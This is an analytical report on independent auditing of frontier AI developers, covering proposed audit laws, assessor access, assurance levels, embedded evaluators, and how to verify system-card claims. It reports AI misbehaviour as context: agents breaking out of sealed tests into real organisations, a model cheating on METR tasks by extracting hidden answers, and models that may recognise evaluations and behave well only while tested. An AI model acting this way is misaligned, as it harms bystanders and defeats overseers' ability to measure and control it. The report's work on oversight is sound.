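| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
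| Assessor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An independent verification organisation with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois text, but the auditor would have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. The low revenue threshold would cover a company that spends heavily on training but has few customers yet, which the Illinois text would not.

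In the adequacy assessment, the verifier would decide whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements applies much more strongly here than in Illinois.

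For example, one verifier might estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that Larch will help cause an epidemic that kills a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. Another might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, for an average of 1,000 deaths. If both expected Larch to save 500 lives a year through its contribution to medicine, only the first would find the risk acceptable. No test of the model could settle which probability was right, and the estimate of 500 lives would be just as debatable.

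The bill gives verifiers a reason not to be lenient, although developers would still choose their own verifiers. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. To protect their licences, verifiers might list every weakness they could think of, which would make the serious weaknesses harder to find.

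The federal government would probably see more of an audit than Illinois will, because the bill's general rule on redactions requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The clause on compliance audits mentions only redacted copies, so the drafters should make clear which rule applies. Each day that a developer breaches the audit and disclosure rules would count as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that published an audit 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

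OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The main dispute is over the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. According to Trahan's office, as reported in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

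On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing, which would also allow stricter state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

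In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. A federal audit law would therefore need Republican support and probably the signature of Trump, who has resisted anything he thinks could hinder the industry.

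Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law in place of the state's if the state has designated that law as a substitute. The federal law must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

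## Giving assessors access inside an AI developer

Illinois will require developers to give auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit, but what is necessary depends on the claim being assessed. An assessor needs access to a model to test whether it can help someone make a virus. To find out whether managers ignored a warning about the model, the assessor needs the managers' emails and may also need to interview the engineer who wrote the warning.

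### What each kind of access can establish

Testers usually sort access to a model into three grades. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines them as follows. With black-box access, an assessor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the score it gives each possible next word. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its design, its training data and the documents about its development.

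An assessor may also need records and people:

| Access | What an assessor could establish about Larch | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a customer can get a particular dangerous answer today | Whether a useless answer comes from ignorance, a trained refusal or a filter |
| A version with safeguards removed | What Larch is able to do | How well the safeguards work |
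| Model internals | Whether Larch shows signs of recognising a test that it doesn't mention | How Larch behaves with real customers |
| Evaluation logs | Whether the developer counted the 97% correctly, and how many runs it recorded | Whether any runs are missing from the logs |
| Training records and earlier versions | Whether Larch saw the test questions in training, and when a bad behaviour first appeared | Whether anyone at the company noticed |
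| Internal documents | What the safety committee received and what it decided | Whether its members read the results |
| Interviews with staff | How people make decisions in practice, and which records to ask for | Whether their memories are accurate and complete |

"Safeguards removed" can mean that a developer has switched off the filters outside a model, or that it has also trained the model to refuse less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's public models. They had relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Switching off a filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To measure the most that Larch can do, an assessor would also need a version that the developer had trained to refuse less. The assessor would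 then have to test the ordinary version separately, because attackers will face that one.

Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because developers may use a model internally long before they sell it. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders would normally test. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of work, but the timing supports its argument, since a test just before release can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier.

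Interviews alone are weak evidence, but they can direct an assessor to better evidence. Suppose a checklist shows that the committee approved Larch on a Monday, but an engineer recalls that managers had announced the decision the previous Friday. The assessor can then ask for messages from that Friday.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusion. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

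| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals, and gaps between documents and practice |
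| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model, detailed logs, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
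| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and inspections of buildings at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor could test Larch for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it gives reliable help with viruses. If the developer said it had run its own virus test only once, the auditor would largely have to believe it. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read some of the logs, and might find four worse runs that the system card left out. But AAL-2 still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and that assumption failed with PIP's breast implants.

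A January 2026 paper placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. It recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon, but described both dates as uncertain.

Their cost estimates are also rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A frontier developer can afford any of these. But Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so fines alone may not persuade a reluctant developer to pay for a deeper audit.

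The levels also set conditions for the auditors. AAL-2 calls for accredited organisations that don't depend too heavily on one client, although nobody yet offers the specialised accreditation the paper recommends. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. By the paper's own account, an AAL-1 engagement is too limited to count as an audit under some other fields' standards. A developer could therefore call Larch "independently audited" after three weeks of API access, so readers would need to know the level to interpret the claim.

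### What developers consider appropriate

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes a more limited role for outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessment as an addition to internal testing that developers use "where appropriate". It gives assessors three possible functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test, examine whether the test measures the right thing, or follow the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
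- Robustness testing means using the assessor's own methods to see whether the conclusion still holds.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. This may improve the tests, but it doesn't provide an outside opinion of them.

The Forum suggests repeating mainly the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible use of limited time. It also notes that exact repetition may be impossible, because assessors need the original instructions and nearly the same version of the model, and because models don't answer identically every time. If an assessor repeated Larch's 1,500 requests and got 96% instead of 97%, chance could explain the difference, but a result of 85% would need another explanation.

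The Forum is less convincing on which models need the most scrutiny. It says targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, with independent methods added for models near or above one. But the developer's own tests determine how far away a model appears to be. If those tests badly underestimate how dangerous Larch is, it will get the lightest outside check when it needs the heaviest. Occasional full assessments of models that seem safe would help catch this mistake.

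Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and examine the whole company, but the Forum's report leaves out auditing and regulatory compliance. A developer could therefore follow the report's advice without showing an outsider how it decides to release a model.

### Protecting secrets during a review

Besides dangerous test requests, developers have to protect the model itself, because anyone who copied Larch's weights could run it without safeguards.

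Hurel and colleagues try to match precautions to the access that an assessor needs. They drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and three workshops held between October and December 2025. Their paper identifies seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login details
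- access that continues after it should have ended

The paper then rates these risks for six kinds of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It assigns each precaution to the developer, the assessor or both. Under its principles of least privilege and time-bound access, an assessor who had to count Larch's refusals again might receive the relevant transcripts for two weeks and have no access to the weights. This level of detail would be a better basis for negotiation than a general claim that access is dangerous. However, the ratings are expert judgements, so they can't show how often assessors leak information. The paper doesn't cover access by government regulators. Google supported the project.

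On-site review is the simplest way to control what leaves the company. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and gave the company a 61-page report.

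The public got only a broad summary of that report. OpenAI could redact it, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. The escorts and devices probably protected OpenAI's secrets well enough during the visit, so the restrictions on publication needed a separate justification.

Assessors could work for longer without an escort in a secure computing environment, like those EU regulators can require for researchers who study platform data. They could search Larch's test logs but not download them. But if the developer ran the environment, it could see which records interested the assessor, and could copy the assessor's private test questions and train its next model on them. A third party could run the environment instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

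### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove a test result without showing anyone the model. South and colleagues proposed such a system in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). For Larch it would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from Larch's weights. Changing any weight would change the code.
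2. It runs the test and generates a mathematical proof that the model with that code produced each answer.
3. Anyone can check the proof against the code without seeing the weights.

Generating these proofs takes a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one piece of text correctly, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 1,500 answers would take one machine up to 375 hours, or about 16 days. Spreading the work across many machines would save time but wouldn't reduce the total computing needed. Many frontier models are probably far larger than the 13-billion-weight model, though developers don't usually publish their size.

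Special hardware offers a method with much less computing overhead. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they ran, a process called attestation. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most ordinary requests to language models, and almost none for larger models. But the signature is trustworthy only if nobody has tampered with the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that people with physical access to a server could use less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and could also undermine the attestation for Nvidia's chips. An AI developer or its cloud provider has that access, so a sceptical auditor would want to inspect the machines. AAL-4 includes taking some hardware apart to look for tampering.

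Neither method would show that the 1,500 requests were difficult, that virologists graded the answers correctly, or that four earlier runs hadn't produced worse results. An auditor also has to confirm that customers receive the tested version, which most outsiders currently can't do. AAL-2 includes a more modest technique that would help with this and needs no special chips. Auditors record a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the signature of the model on sale.

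### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring "embedded evaluators" into the company. These evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

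The companies soon disagreed with evaluators about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Within days, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that organisations it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

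Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. In October it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

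### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The terms differ between assessors, and the blogger thezvi quotes many of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Main task | Time or access | Notable limit |
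|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff they may talk to |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
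| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined in detail | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It can examine relevant code, training data, and records of the model's reasoning and rewards, and it can query versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

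Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits essential. These terms are better than the summer pilot's, which didn't let METR and Redwood disclose redactions.

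Critics say the agreements give assessors far less access than employees have. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who believed that managers had hidden a bad result would have good reason to keep quiet.

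Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors can investigate. Goodfire's independence is especially open to doubt because its work resembles ordinary consulting. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

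OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The narrow scope also has some advantages, since Apollo will have about 24 person-months for four related questions and could produce better answers than a brief review of the whole company would. On those questions, its access to training records goes well beyond AAL-1. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an Illinois auditor will have to do from 2028.

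### Delay, leaks and legal exposure

Careful assessment takes time that developers may not want to spend. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Delaying the release until the institute could verify it would have cost OpenAI some sales. Starting assessments earlier would reduce the delay, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test methods are most useful while the developer can still change them.

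Assessors may also receive more material than they can read. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More files would have helped very little without more time or people.

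Developers also worry that assessors will take secrets to competitors. In October, developers discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, Reuters reports. Both measures could prevent leaks, but an employee may speak less freely to assessors when a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would also limit how many developers the few qualified people could assess. If Apollo's six staff couldn't work elsewhere for four months, another developer's model might go without their scrutiny.

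Employees who help assessors can also face trouble. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, staff need clear written rules on what they may tell an assessor, because without them cautious employees will say nothing.

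Outsiders who test a model without the developer's invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because terms of use often forbid bypassing safeguards. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence wanted "safe harbours", legal protections for testers acting in good faith (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, and they want people who are harmed to still have someone to hold liable.

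### Tests that reached real organisations

That condition became more important in 2026, when some outside testing affected organisations that had no part in it. Testers measuring a model's ability to break into computers often reduce its safeguards and give it practice targets on a network that is supposed to be sealed. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries. It blamed a combination of the testing arrangements and the models' growing abilities. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered real organisations' systems. According to a headline from ITPro, which published *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, misconfigurations by a single testing firm caused incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

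The RUSI paper mostly covers risks to a developer's model or data, whereas these incidents harmed bystanders. The incidents also show a danger of relying on very few assessors, since one firm can repeat a mistake with every developer that hires it.

An accreditation body could require any laboratory that runs such tests, including a developer's, to prove before each test that its network is sealed. Moving all the tests inside the developers wouldn't solve the problem, because the Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Laboratories would have to repeat the check for every new model, since a network that contained Larch might not contain its successor.

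## Checking a system card claim by claim

An assessor with good access still has to choose a procedure for each claim. The assessor can repeat the developer's test (re-performance) or read the records from the original test (log inspection). Interviews can establish how people reached a decision. Expert review, in which specialists judge an argument, is often the only way to examine a claim about risk.

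Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its tests and methods, mentions outside testing and rates the overall risk. The company gave further results in its launch material.

### A test score: 85% fewer attempts

Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 would cross boundaries that testers had set. The model tried to get round them about 85% less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic called every attempt low-severity and "self-reported", apparently meaning that the model disclosed it.

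An assessor would first ask for the counts behind the percentage. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, Opus 5 made 20 attempts and Opus 5.5 made 3. That is a fall of 85%, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 96%. With 200 and 30 attempts in 10,000 runs each, the interval would narrow to about 78% to 90%.

The assessor would then repeat some of the scenarios on the same versions of both models, and read transcripts of the original runs to check the scoring. If a proportion q of the transcripts is mis-scored, a random sample of m transcripts will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For an error rate of 5% and a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

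| Share of transcripts mis-scored | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A random sample is good at exposing a careless scorer but can easily miss a few important mistakes. If 2,000 transcripts included ten serious attempts that the scorer had marked as harmless, a sample of 60 would have only about a 26% chance of including any of them. The assessor should also search all the transcripts for warning signs, such as commands that contact an outside network. Attempts that the model did not mention matter most, because a scorer that relied on the model's own account would miss all of them.

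If an assessor sees no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, which gives the 1% figure for 300 requests to Larch. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and its numerator is about 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a separate test, uses roughly 2,000 scenarios. If a dangerous behaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.15%. At a million sessions a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,500 failures daily.

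The runs also have to be independent. If 300 clean runs were ten repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the model did the same thing in every repeat of a scenario, the assessor would have only 30 independent observations and an upper bound of about 10%. As with Larch, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

Success rates based on few attempts are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts, or 97.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 87% to 99.9%.

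### A method: testing without the production safeguards

Anthropic states that it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". In those tests, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests for help with computer security than any other model in the comparison. With those safeguards on, customers may see more refusals than the card reports. But if some safeguards were on by mistake during the tests, the model itself refuses even less often than Anthropic thinks.

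An assessor could settle most of this from the test's configuration files, the exact version of the model and the records of which filters ran. The assessor could also rerun a small part of the test, sending 100 of the malicious requests once with the production filters and once without. If the results were the same, either the filters do nothing for such requests or they were on during the supposedly unfiltered test, and the assessor should be able to tell which from the logs.

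An assessor who only repeats a test can miss an error in the developer's account of its methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, used to train the model were from the public training set. Anthropic had in fact trained it on a mix of the public training and test puzzles. The company corrected the card and explained that the reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set that it had not used in training. An assessor who repeated the test on that set could have reproduced the score without noticing the false statement, but would have found it by checking the training records.

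The assessor's report also has to identify which edition of the card it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog that lists several corrections from its first two weeks. One was a minor change to a score, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed how the card described an earlier promise. The first edition said it covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the correction changed this to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched the original promise, but an auditor using the first edition might have held the company to a promise it never made.

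Even with every file, an assessor couldn't be sure that a test drew out the most dangerous behaviour the model is capable of, because configuration files record only the test's settings.

### A review process: "external testing"

Anthropic also reports in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". To check the claim about external testing, an assessor would compare the testers' first draft with the published version, read their agreement with Anthropic and interview them without Anthropic present.

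METR, one of the testers, has already published some of the answers. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, without payment, using API access over ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

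So even an accurate "consistent with" provides weak support. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.9 times as fast, the company would be below its threshold, but many people would call that a dramatic acceleration. Five tasks can show something about the model's ability but very little about the speed of a whole company. An assessor could confirm every detail of the process and would still have to tell readers that the process didn't test whether the threshold had been crossed.

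Readers can easily read too much into such a statement. The headline of Key4biz's *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* calls Opus 5.5 the first model approved by outside parties, but the article explains that the testing was neither a certification nor an independent authorisation. METR has published evaluations of companies' models since 2023, so outside testing was not new either.

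Internal reviews leave different evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that takes place before the company uses a model internally. An assessor could compare the date of that review with the first entry in the model's access log to see whether the review came first. The assessor could also ask each reviewer separately what would have made them object. To judge how thorough the reviewers were, the assessor would have to rely on their memories and any notes they kept.

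### A risk judgement: "low"

Overall, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in the Opus 5.5 card. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. No test can measure this risk directly, so an assessor would ask for Anthropic's whole argument and have experts look for weaknesses in it.

The argument in the August risk report has eight main claims, several of which divide into smaller ones. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of its behaviour. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

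Suppose one expert takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance that the model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Another expert might take the same words to mean 10% and 50%, which gives 5%, about six times as much. The two experts could agree with every sentence in the report and still disagree about whether the risk is low. The assessor would need to get numbers, or at least ranges, from the people who wrote the claims.

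The experts would also examine how Anthropic supports each claim. Claim 3 rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour. Both could be misleading for the same reason: the model could recognise the tests and behave well during them, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, writing that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The report also includes a review by Claude, which might catch errors of reasoning but can't count as independent.

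The argument centres on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", and treats other models separately. An assessor would also ask which model "Model 2" was and, if it wasn't Opus 5.5, why an argument from August still held for Opus 5.5, which was released in late September.

The rating has also changed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low". The two ratings may not cover exactly the same thing, but an assessor should find out why the company went from "very low" to "low". The assessor should also find out what evidence would have led it to choose "moderate", because the rating is not much of a test if nobody can say what would have raised it.

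Two competent experts might still disagree. A useful report would set out both views and identify the claim they disagree about.

### Runs that nobody handed over

An assessor using either sampling formula cannot detect a run that the developer left out of the files, however large the sample. As with Facebook's data, the assessor needs a separate record to compare the files with. Besides the log of jobs on its computers, an AI developer usually has bills for computing and a count of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that each account has used.

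For example, suppose 2,000 transcripts average 20,000 tokens each, or 40 million in total, but the testing team's account used 46 million in the same period. The other 6 million tokens would be enough for 300 more runs. There may be an innocent explanation, such as crashed runs or an engineer trying out the software. The developer should be able to list the excluded runs with a reason for each, and the assessor can then sample that list too.

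Assessors can judge exclusions much more easily when the developer has written down the rules in advance. An engineer who decides after seeing a bad result that the run had a "technical fault" may be sincere. A dated test plan that states the number of runs and the grounds for discarding one would let the assessor tell whether an exclusion followed an existing rule or was justified only after the result was known.

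A developer could still run an embarrassing test from another team's account. The assessor should therefore ask for every job that used the model, not only those run by the testing team.

A system card can correctly report that the model on sale passed a test while omitting that earlier versions failed it. Suppose engineers trained the model further after each failure, and it passed on the tenth attempt. The model may have learned to pass that particular test, so readers need to know about the first nine attempts. There is no agreed rule for how much of this history a system card should include.

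### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have already reviewed several risk arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts. An assessor with both versions can judge whether the company removed anything that would change a reader's mind, which the public cannot do.

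METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the 11 February version of the report, which METR received unredacted along with other material. METR published the review on 12 March, about five weeks after the model's release. The review was mainly an expert assessment of a written argument.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment, because it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR knew of some minor bad behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of reasoning in which a model hides its aims.

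METR explained that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it before a release. If a law had required METR's opinion before the launch, METR would have had to give a less confident one.

Later reviews have taken even longer. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR reviewed two versions of the text and promised a further review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion.

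### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Testers give the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

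METR then fits a curve to the results. In one form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, h lies beyond anything in the test and depends heavily on a handful of results.

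METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also slipped code that revealed a task's hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
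|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

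A second laboratory could repeat the test, agree with METR on every transcript, and still publish a figure more than twenty times as high. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

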